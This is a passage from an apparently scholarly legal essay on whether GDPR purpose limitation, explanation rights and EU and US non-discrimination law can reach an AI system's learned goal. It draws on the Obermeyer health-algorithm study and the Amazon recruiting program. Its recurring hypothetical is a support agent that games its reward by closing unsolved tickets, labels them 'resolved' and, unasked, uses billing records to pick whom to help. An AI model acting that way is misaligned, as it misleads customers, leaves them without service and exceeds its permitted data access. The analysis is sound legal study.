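If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot adopt a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

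### GDPR mimesis and the draft AI Act

Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue that the influence of data protection law extends well beyond individual rights. They use the term "GDPR mimesis" for a tendency of new EU technology laws to imitate the GDPR's whole regulatory approach, and they propose three tests for it:

- Definitions: the law creates its own set of roles, in which a decision-maker affects passive recipients directly or through intermediaries.
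- Substance: it combines general principles with rules for specific cases, as the GDPR does.
- Institutions: it sets up a new administrative system to monitor and enforce it.

A law has to meet all three, since many unrelated laws have special definitions or establish a new authority.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert find parallels with data protection law in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. In their reading, the provider corresponds to the data controller, importers and distributors are intermediaries, and users are the passive recipients. They also point to the draft's exemption for personal use, certification, registration of AI systems, EU representatives for foreign companies and, perhaps most importantly, a principle of accountability. They compare its national supervisory authorities and European AI Board with the authorities and board that enforce the GDPR.

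One could object that the draft's basic structure comes from product law. Importers, distributors and declarations of conformity are standard there, and the Commission's explanatory memorandum acknowledged the connection with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules. Papakonstantinou and De Hert reply that these similarities are external and that the GDPR's rights-based approach is still unmistakable. They argue that the product scheme has no principle of accountability, does not require its enforcement authorities to be "impartial and objective", and has no body like the AI Board.

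The reply is fairly convincing about the board but much less so about accountability. The provisions it cites include a duty to give authorities the documents that show a system's conformity, and manufacturers already have such a duty under product law.

Their test for definitions is also too easy to pass. *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* (2021), an earlier version of their argument on the European Law Blog, applied it to the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. It matched "data holders" with the GDPR's data subjects and "data users" with its controllers, but the 2022 article matched them the other way round. If both versions count as imitation, almost any law that assigns roles could pass.

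The comparison of users with data subjects has a similar problem. The draft AI Act defined a "user" as a person or organisation using a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A bank that uses an AI system to score loan applicants would be a user, which makes it closer to a controller under the GDPR. The applicants would have no defined role.

The thesis better fits an earlier text, the regulation on ethical principles for AI that the European Parliament proposed in 2020. It included national supervisory authorities, risk assessments and a certificate of ethical compliance. The European Law Blog post compares the risk assessments with the GDPR's impact assessments, and the certificate with the GDPR's data protection seal. The proposal's main roles were developer, deployer and user, the same roles the expert group had addressed in its guidelines.

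The guidelines share much of their substance with data protection law, but they would fail the test for institutions because no authority enforced them. By Papakonstantinou and De Hert's standard, this partial resemblance is not GDPR mimesis.

### The rights that people lost

The GDPR gave CK enforceable rights, so she could take her dispute over a €10 contract to a public authority and then to the courts. Depending on the circumstances, people can also have their data corrected or erased, object to its processing and claim compensation. The expert group turned parts of this law into requirements for AI systems that cover many of the same subjects, but it gave the people affected no way to enforce them.

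The High-Level Expert Group on AI dropped some rights even as ethical commitments. Its draft principle of autonomy included a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, a right to opt out and a right of withdrawal. These went further than Article 22, which is limited to solely automated decisions with significant effects. The final version of the principle omits them, though the transparency requirement keeps a weaker form, an option to deal with a human instead where fundamental rights make this necessary.

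The draft AI Act also lacked rights for users, which Papakonstantinou and De Hert call a most notable difference from the GDPR. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the draft took over the GDPR's rights-based approach. Article 86 of the final Act, adopted in 2024, does give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

The change came partly from the format. A list of properties describes what a system should be like, so it is naturally addressed to the developer, whereas a right belongs to a particular person and imposes a duty on someone else. An advantage of the new format was that the requirements could also apply to systems that process no personal data, such as a robot that moves pallets in an empty warehouse.

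### What the duty to explain covers

CK won an explanation of how a company used her data to reach a result about her. Such an explanation could reveal something about the specified objective. Suppose a credit agency trained its system to predict how much profit a customer would bring rather than whether she would repay. A customer might then learn that she would have scored higher if she had regularly paid late fees, and guess that the system was predicting profit. A court might treat the objective as one of the "principles" that the company has to explain, though the CJEU did not need to decide this. But the right to an explanation does not itself set a standard for what the objective should be.

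A learned goal is harder to see from a single decision. Suppose the broadband company's ticket agent can also disconnect customers, and it cuts off a woman's line and closes her ticket. Disconnection would probably be significant enough for Article 22. The company might truthfully explain that the agent relied on her payment history and number of previous complaints, and that it would have passed her case to staff if she had complained three times before. She could use this explanation to contest the decision, but she could not tell from it that the agent closes tickets whenever it cannot solve a problem. That pattern appears only when someone compares many cases.

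An explanation under Article 15 can show what would have happened if the facts about one person had been different, while a test of a learned goal shows what the agent would do if its situation were different. An impact assessment under Article 35 covers more than individual cases, and a careful one might uncover the ticket agent's behaviour. But it measures the processing against the controller's purposes and the risks to people, so the company would not have to establish what goal the agent itself was pursuing.

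The expert group's draft came closer to addressing this question than the GDPR does. Under the principle of explicability, it allowed individuals and groups to request evidence of the instructions given to a system, including "the discovery or prediction sought". For the ticket agent, an honest answer would disclose the reward for closed tickets, but the answer would be the same if the agent had learned to make customers say "thank you".

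## Whose purposes does purpose limitation bind?

Purpose limitation applies to the controller's purposes, although it seems the GDPR rule most likely to cover a system's own goals. Article 5(1)(b) requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". The broadband company is therefore not usually in breach just because its ticket agent, which handles personal data, aims to close tickets rather than help customers.

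### The two parts of the rule

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, gave the fullest official account of the rule in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). It was interpreting the 1995 Directive, but the GDPR kept the rule's wording almost unchanged.

The first part of the rule, purpose specification, requires the controller to decide what it will use data for by the time it collects them. The purpose must be detailed enough to show which kinds of processing it covers. According to the Article 29 Working Party, "marketing purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. The controller must also express the purpose clearly enough for its staff, the authorities and the people concerned to understand it in the same way. The purpose must be lawful in the broadest sense, which includes complying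 with employment and consumer law. Several other duties depend on this step, since nobody can tell which data a controller needs, or for how long, without knowing what it needs them for.

The second part, compatible use, allows a controller to use data for a new purpose that is not incompatible with the original one. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of an online shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. The shop can obviously use a customer's address and bank details each week to deliver the box and take payment. If it wants to send her offers for dairy products or pass her details to a butcher, it must first assess whether the new use is compatible. In a third version, the shop installs off-the-shelf pricing software that detects what kind of computer she has and secretly gives bigger discounts to Windows users than to Apple users. The Working Party considered this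 use obviously incompatible.

For the cases in between, the Working Party proposed four factors and recommended that legislators adopt them. Article 6(4) of the GDPR contains much the same list, with one factor split in two:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, such as whether they reveal someone's health;
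- the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The controller does not need this assessment if the person consents to the new use, or if a law that meets certain conditions provides for it.

### Only a person or body can be a controller

The GDPR defines a controller as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that determines the purposes and means of processing. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can hold its own rights and duties. Software is none of these, so it cannot determine a purpose in the GDPR's sense. The definition of a processor uses the same list.

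Suppose the broadband company had hired a call centre instead of buying the ticket agent. If the call centre used the customers' phone numbers to sell its own insurance, Article 28(10) of the GDPR would treat it as a controller for that use, because it would be pursuing its own purpose. This rule applies only to people and organisations, so the ticket agent would not become a controller if it began to use the phone numbers in some way of its own. Responsibility would normally stay with the broadband company, though the supplier could also be responsible, for instance if it used the customers' messages to train its next product.

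Data protection authorities look beyond the purpose that a controller states. The Article 29 Working Party warned that what a controller claims may differ from what it "pursued in practice", and that compliance depends on the actual purpose. If a privacy notice is misleading, the authorities have to reconstruct the purpose from the facts. This resembles inferring an AI system's learned goal from its behaviour, but the authorities are trying to establish the controller's purpose.

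The agent's behaviour can still be evidence of the company's purpose. Suppose the managers learn that hundreds of customers complain again after the agent closes their tickets, and they keep the agent because it saves on staff. An authority might conclude that the company's actual purpose is to get rid of complaints cheaply. If the managers don't know about the pattern, the same behaviour hardly supports that conclusion. The agent has the same learned goal in both cases, so the legal difference comes from what the managers know and want.

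### How the ticket agent can stay within the stated purpose

The company's privacy notice states that it uses names, account details and messages to deal with complaints. A customer writes that her line is dead. The agent reads her message, looks up her account, sends her a polite stock answer and closes the ticket. An agent that aimed to help her would read the same message and account, but would then book an engineer. Both agents use her data for customer support. The helpful one uses more of it, because it has to give the engineer her address.

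The compatibility factors do not apply here because the company has not adopted a new purpose. Her lawyer could point out that Article 5(1)(b) prohibits processing "in a manner" incompatible with the original purpose, which does not seem to require anyone to have a second purpose. The Article 29 Working Party similarly included data processed "in a way or for additional purposes" that a reasonable person would find objectionable.

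The customer would object mainly because nobody repaired her line. If a human employee had read the same message and put her off with an excuse, the company would have used her data for support, but the support would have been poor. If purpose limitation were read to cover this, almost any poor service involving a customer file would breach data protection law.

### When the agent puts data to a new use

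The result changes if the agent uses data for a purpose the company never mentioned. Suppose the company gives it access to billing records to answer questions about invoices. The agent finds that customers who have paid late rarely complain twice, perhaps because they fear disconnection. Without being asked, it starts checking payment histories and sending the stock answer mainly to late payers.

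PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation* recognises that an AI tool may reuse data automatically, but still expects the controller to determine the purpose at the start. The next table applies the factors in Article 6(4) to the agent's use of payment histories. For comparison, it also applies them to training the agent on old tickets, a reuse that the company might choose deliberately.

| Factor | Training the agent on old tickets | Using payment histories to decide whom to help |
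|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since both concern support | Weak, since billing has little to do with repairs |
| Context | Customers may expect a company to learn from past complaints | Customers would not expect a late payment to affect a repair |
| Nature of the data | Mostly routine, though some messages may mention illness | Financial |
| Consequences | Probably minor for the people in the old tickets | Some people go without a working connection |
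| Safeguards | The company can remove names and account numbers first | None, because nobody knows about the use |

The training could well be compatible, depending on the safeguards. The use of payment histories almost certainly is not, and the broadband company would have to answer for it. The company decided to use the agent and gave it access to the billing records, so as the controller it must show that the processing complies with the GDPR. The vegetable shop was similarly responsible for what its off-the-shelf pricing software did. A data protection authority could fine the company or order it to stop, and customers could claim compensation. The company might then have a contractual claim against its supplier.

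The breach lies only in using the billing records. The company could end it by cutting off the agent's access to them, even if the agent kept closing every ticket it could not solve. If the agent had sent the stock answer to customers at random, it would not have used their payment histories.

### Could a broader reading cover the agent's goal?

A lawyer for the customers might still argue that a company has not really specified what it uses their data for if it cannot say what its system optimises. If that failed, she might argue that a system with the wrong goal is bound to violate some other part of the GDPR, such as fairness, accuracy or data protection by design. Each argument covers some cases.

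The argument about specification works best when a system's specified objective contradicts the privacy notice. For example, if a credit agency promised to predict repayment but trained its system to predict profit, the training code would be good evidence that the stated purpose was false. The ticket agent is different, because the broadband company does use the messages to deal with complaints. The GDPR also distinguishes the purposes of processing from the means, and a reward for closed tickets is closer to the means. Similarly, an employer can state why it keeps customer files without knowing what motivates each employee who opens them.

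A stronger argument concerns necessity. Most legal grounds for processing personal data require the processing to be necessary for something, such as performing a contract or pursuing a legitimate interest. To test necessity for legitimate interests, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, asks in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) whether the processing will allow the controller to pursue its purpose and whether a less intrusive method would do.

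An agent that never solved a problem would probably fail the first part, since the company would be processing messages for a purpose it had no prospect of achieving. But the ticket agent solves 700 of every 1,000 tickets. Even for the other 300, someone or something has to read the message to learn that the problem is hard. The necessity test is whether the processing can serve the company's purpose, and a system can serve that purpose well enough while pursuing a different goal.

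Fairness is probably the customers' best argument. The EDPB describes unfair processing as including processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. If the agent uses a customer's data to tell her that it has fixed her line when it has not, an authority could find a breach based on how the company treated her, without examining anyone's purpose. But in a month of easy tickets, the authority would find nothing unfair, even though the agent had the same goal. An agent that aimed to help customers could also mislead them because of a software bug, and that might be unfair too.

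The argument from accuracy depends on how the agent labels a ticket. If it marks the ticket "resolved" when the line is still dead, the company holds a false record about an identifiable person and must take reasonable steps to correct it. The supplier could avoid this problem by changing the label to "closed", which would be true even if the line were still dead.

Article 25, on data protection by design, comes closest to requiring a test of the agent's goal. The duty lasts as long as the processing, and for an agent with access to many records, one sensible measure would be to test how it uses them in unusual situations. Such tests could easily reveal that it closes hard tickets without solving them. But Article 25 would require the company to correct this only if it violated one of the data protection principles, for example because the agent misled customers. The duty also falls on the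 controller, while here the supplier can change the reward, and the GDPR only encourages suppliers to consider data protection when they design their products.

### From personal data to trained models

AI training has strained purpose limitation in a different way. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty programme data to train machine learning models, but often want to reuse them for prediction. Developers may also not know at the start what a model will be for, which makes it hard to specify a purpose.

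The EDPB dealt with part of this problem in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. It said that the development and deployment of a model may have the same purpose or separate ones. In its view, a developer that does not yet know the exact use should still know something about the context, such as whether it will sell the model or keep it for internal use. Authorities should expect the developer to describe the type of model and its expected functionalities. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, was similarly flexible in its February 2025 recommendations. Under these, if the developer of a general-purpose system cannot define every future application, it may describe the type of system and illustrate its main potential functions.

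Both approaches let developers state their purposes more broadly, but the purposes are still the developers' own. The EDPB describes training as the stage at which models learn "to perform their intended task". That description doesn't cover training runs in which the model learns something else.

The opinion expressly leaves out two provisions that matter for the ticket agent, the compatibility factors in Article 6(4) and data protection by design, although the EDPB noted that both may be important for AI models. A company that wants to train an agent on old customer records therefore still has to rely largely on general guidance to assess compatibility.

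The opinion is more specific about the consequences of unlawful training. An authority can order the developer to erase some or all of a dataset, or even the model, if that is proportionate. Another company that deploys a model still containing personal data should first have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining identifiable people's training data from it is insignificant.

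An order to erase the model would also remove whatever goal it had learned. But the order would be based on the unlawful use of data, so a well-behaved model could face erasure while a badly behaved one trained on lawful data would not.

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) is mainly about anonymous models. Its hypothetical example is a university hospital that trains a model to recognise psychiatric disorders from patients' voices. The patients volunteer their recordings for research, and the hospital anonymises both the recordings and the model. It can then sell the model to an insurance company, which uses it on people who phone to apply for a policy. The GDPR covers the insurer's use of applicants' voices, but applicants who need insurance may have little choice but to consent. The GDPR no longer ties the model to the research that the patients agreed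 to support.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose to extend purpose limitation to the model. Under their main definition, a model could be trained, used and transferred only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. A second definition would require anyone who wanted to train a model on a dataset to prove the dataset's original purposes, even if the data were now anonymous. Developers would also have to register models with high-risk secondary uses. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024), a German version of the argument, proposes that the model's purposes need only be compatible with those of the data.

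The compatibility standard seems more workable. A large language model learns from text that millions of people wrote for different reasons, so it is hard to see which purposes the stricter rule would allow. A broad purpose such as "medical care", Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, would be easier to comply with but would rule out less. They criticise the existing compatibility test because controllers apply it themselves and its criteria are vague. A rule for models that used the same test could have the same weaknesses.

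The proposal would regulate the trained model itself, but the purposes would still be those of the people who collect the data, build the model and use it. Whatever goals the ticket agent had learned, it would comply if the supplier had trained it on support tickets and the broadband company used it for support. The company would break the rule if it sold the agent to a debt collector. This limit is reasonable for a proposal about who gains power from a model, but even such a substantial extension of purpose limitation would not produce a goal requirement.

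### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is also considering changes that would make it easier to train AI on personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes the Omnibus as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs by amending the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. The changes to the AI Act went through separately and faster. Parliament approved them in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval later that month.

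The changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in late 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and streamline the rules on AI training. In *AI* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb called the result "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies.

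Parliament was further from agreement. Earlier in October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from its members. Parliament and the Council have to agree on a common text before anything changes. On 17 November, an article listed on *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR amendments as planned.

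Permission to train AI on personal data would not necessarily settle whether a particular reuse is compatible with the original purpose. The Article 29 Working Party insisted that compatibility and a legal ground for processing are separate requirements, and that a new legal ground alone cannot justify an incompatible use. Unless the final text also changes how these requirements relate, the broadband company might still have to show that training its agent on old billing records is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, even if it has a legal ground for the training.

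## Does non-discrimination law test a system's results, its reasons or its objective?

Non-discrimination law can apply to an AI system's results even if nobody intended them. It might therefore cover behaviour that purpose limitation misses, such as the ticket agent's repeated use of stock answers. Only one stage of some cases is an outcome test, meaning a legal test of a system's results, whatever produced them. At other stages, a court has to examine the ground for a decision, someone's intent, or the aim of the employer or company responsible.

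### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

EU Directives 2000/43, on racial and ethnic origin, and 2000/78, on employment, define direct and indirect discrimination in nearly the same words. An employer that refuses to interview Roma applicants discriminates directly, because it treats them less favourably than others in a comparable situation. Requiring a driving licence for a desk job is an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that may discriminate indirectly against people whose disabilities prevent them from driving.

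US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy or practice has a statistically significant impact on a protected group, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

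The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept Black employees at its North Carolina plant in the lowest-paid department until 1965. It then required a high school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests to move to better jobs. Employees who had never met these requirements were already doing those jobs well. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Congress had directed the law "to the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

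Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a claim. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

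| Test | What the claimant must show | Intent required? | Can the defendant justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Worse treatment on a protected ground | No | Generally not |
| Disparate treatment (US) | Intentionally worse treatment because of a protected characteristic | Yes | Only in narrow exceptions |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | No | Yes, by a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |
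| Disparate impact (US) | A specific practice that causes a disparity | No | Yes, by job-relatedness and business necessity |

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test in this field comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other US federal agencies. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

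Suppose a company's job application screening program invites 60 of 100 men and 36 of 80 women to an interview. The selection rates are 60% for men and 45% for women, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the program had invited three more women, their rate would have been 48.75% and the ratio 0.81, just above the threshold.

The rule is only a guide. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if very few people applied. The answer also depends on whether one compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. A program that rejects 2% of men and 4% of women accepts 98% and 96%. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.98, although women are twice as likely to be rejected.

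A developer can do this calculation without knowing how the program works or what anyone wanted it to do, so to that extent it tests only outcomes. But a ratio of 0.75 does not decide the case, because the employer can still argue that its selection method measures something the job requires.

### Justification in EU law

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case, the CJEU considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule began in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The CJEU said that these figures did not seem to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, later decided that the gap had persisted long enough, but upheld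 the rule because the government had justified it as a way to encourage hiring.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) reviewed European case law and found no consistent threshold of this kind. Courts often reached a decision without statistics, relying on common sense or what seemed obvious about a rule's effects. They also chose which groups to compare based on the facts of each case. Wachter and her co-authors concluded that developers cannot build a general test for unlawful discrimination into a system. They proposed a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for judges to interpret. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, within relevant categories such as applicants for the same job.

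The justification step is even harder to automate. Suppose a courier company's program rejects applicants who live more than five kilometres from the depot, and most of the city's Roma residents live further away. The company says it wants its couriers to arrive on time. A court would probably accept that aim as legitimate, and would then consider whether people who live nearby are more punctual. Even if they are, the rule may be unnecessary, because the company could ask applicants how they would travel to work or look at their attendance in previous jobs.

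None of this can be determined from the program's results. The aim is the company's, and the company may not have thought about it carefully before someone complained. Some aims are also weaker justifications than others. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), another sex discrimination case, the CJEU held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely on the ground that avoiding it would cost more.

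A company may still have to explain unequal results. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, men at a Danish employer earned 6.85% more on average than women, and the pay system was so opaque that the women could not tell why. The CJEU held that, in such a system, if women's average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. The same reasoning could help people who face an opaque algorithm.

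### What the expert group kept

The High-Level Expert Group on AI defined discrimination in its 2018 draft as "the variability of AI results between individuals or groups of people" that intentionally or unintentionally exploits differences in their characteristics and may harm them. The group cited Directive 2000/78, but its definition was closer to indirect discrimination because it began with results and did not require a reason.

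The group left the justification step out of this requirement, even though it wrote in the draft's section on rights that non-discrimination permits distinctions "based on objective justifications". Read literally, the requirement could cover differences that a court would allow.

The draft's practical advice was mostly about data. The group warned that a learning system would follow the patterns in a biased or incomplete data set, and recommended looking for bias early in development. Under data governance, it suggested that developers could also deal with known problems in training by requiring "a symmetric behaviour" from the system. Such a requirement resembles an outcome test, though an engineer would apply it rather than a court.

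The final guidelines kept the language of results, interpreting equality to mean that a system's operations cannot generate "unfairly biased outputs". The word "unfairly" allows for justified differences but does not specify how to identify them. The group also recommended oversight processes to examine "the system's purpose, constraints, requirements and decisions". Because these processes were meant to counteract unfair bias, a badly chosen purpose that affected everyone equally would not be a failure under this heading.

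The group thus kept the part of discrimination law that is easiest to translate into a property of a system. A developer can measure a disparity in outputs before selling a product, but the aim that justifies the disparity is the customer's and may differ between customers.

### The reasons for a decision

*CHEZ* (2015) shows that reasons matter in EU law. A Bulgarian electricity company of that name installed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a district of Dupnitsa where most residents were Roma. Elsewhere it put them no higher than 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

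The CJEU held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. It left that finding to the Bulgarian court, but pointed to signs of stereotyping, such as the company's assertion that Roma people were mainly responsible for the damage. If the reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity, the same practice, with every meter at the same height, could still be indirect discrimination. The company would then have to show that no less restrictive measure would protect the network and that the harm to residents was not excessive.

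A reason in this sense does not have to be hostile. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age use its swimming pool for free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, although both were 61. The council wanted to help people with less money, but the House of Lords still found direct sex discrimination because the pension age differed for men and women.

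Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth apply this reasoning to AI in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022). They challenge the widespread view that the law should treat algorithmic bias mainly as indirect discrimination, and argue that some common forms of bias could be direct discrimination. One example is an experimental recruitment program that Amazon trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program gave lower ratings to CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Attendance at a women's college identifies an applicant as a woman about as reliably as a ticked box marked "female".

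Whether discrimination is classified as direct or indirect matters because a defendant can rarely justify direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-part inquiry into whether an algorithm treats people differently on a protected ground. A court would first establish whether an input or combination of inputs can stand in for the protected characteristic, and then whether the algorithm uses it that way. This requires evidence about how the system works, so a table of selection rates would not be enough.

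Other definitions are harder to apply to software. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) defines direct discrimination as treating a person adversely and regarding a protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. It is unclear whether a recruitment program regards anything as a factor in favour of a decision. One could apply the definition to the people who built or use the program, but Amazon's engineers presumably did not want to reject women. The problem is greater for disparate treatment in US law because it requires intent.

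Even if an inquiry established the grounds for a system's decision, it would not establish the system's objective. The recruitment program may have been trained to find applicants like those Amazon had hired before, and used the word "women's" to do it. An agent can also pursue the wrong objective without using a protected characteristic, as the ticket agent does when it closes tickets because they are hard, regardless of who the customer is.

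### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known case of discrimination research exposing a badly chosen objective. It studied a commercial program used in US healthcare to help choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Programs of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

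The program gave each patient a risk score. At the large teaching hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the extra care. Doctors received the names of those above the 55th percentile and decided whether to refer them. The researchers had scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

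The program did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An audit that compared predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong.

The researchers then compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. They also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and diabetes control. This happened because less money was spent on their care. A Black patient cost on average $1,801 less per year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The study discusses several likely causes,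 including difficulty getting to a clinic and lower trust in doctors. Cost was therefore a poor measure of need, especially for Black patients.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

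They also tested the objective directly, by training new models on the same data to predict different things. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new objective that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%.

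Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who automatically qualified, so the program selected them at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, it would have appeared to favour them. The researchers could see the disadvantage only by comparing people who were equally ill, which required a measure of health independent of the program's target.

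Discrimination law could have raised the same question about the objective if the study's findings had come before a court. In Europe, a hospital would have to show that predicting cost was an appropriate and necessary way to find the patients who needed extra care. The model that predicted chronic conditions would be strong evidence that it was not. In a US employment case, such a model could serve as the less discriminatory alternative at the third step. A court may therefore judge a system's specified objective, but only after someone has found a disparity.

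The error in the health program came from what people chose to predict. The program did what its developers had trained it to do, and replacing the prediction target largely solved the problem. The study provides much less evidence about how to detect a learned goal that differs from a well-chosen specified objective.

### If the error had fallen equally

If Black and white patients with the same illnesses had had the same medical costs, cost would still have been a poor measure of need for people who avoid doctors, live far from a hospital or cannot take time off work. The program would have missed these people at the same rate in every racial group. A researcher could still have found the mistake by comparing scores with health records, but the patients would have had no claim of racial discrimination.

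The ticket agent solves 700 of every 1,000 tickets. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 come from members of an ethnic minority.

| | Minority customers (200 tickets) | Other customers (800 tickets) | Ratio of solution rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tickets spread evenly | 140 solved (70%) | 560 solved (70%) | 1.00 |
| Hard tickets concentrated in the minority's district | 110 solved (55%) | 590 solved (about 74%) | 0.75 |

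In the second row, many minority customers live in older buildings with bad wiring, so their faults are harder to repair. Directive 2000/43 covers services, so these customers might have a good claim of indirect discrimination. The company could defend using an automated agent as a way to answer customers quickly, but it would struggle to show that it needed to give false reassurance to do so. In the first row, nobody has such a claim, even though the agent has the same learned goal and 300 customers are also left without a repair.

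The company could also remedy the disparity without changing the agent's goal. If staff took over 30 of the minority's hard tickets, the solution rate for that group would rise to 70% and the ratio to 0.95. The agent would still close every other ticket it could not solve.

Conversely, an agent can fail an outcome test while pursuing the intended goal. If it tried to help every customer but had trouble understanding one group's dialect, it would solve fewer of that group's problems. Discrimination law would rightly apply, although the fault would lie in the agent's ability rather than its goal. A disparity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad goal.

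A difference between groups is still useful evidence. Companies collect data on such differences partly because the law gives them a reason to, and an unexplained difference may lead someone to examine the objective, as it did with the health program. But this depends on the harm being uneven and following a characteristic that the law protects. If the hard tickets all came from rural customers, the pattern would be just as strong but would normally have no legal significance.

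### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, even this indirect route to a system's objective has narrowed. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing the relevant laws, and the Attorney General to start removing disparate impact from the regulations under Title VI. That law prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money.

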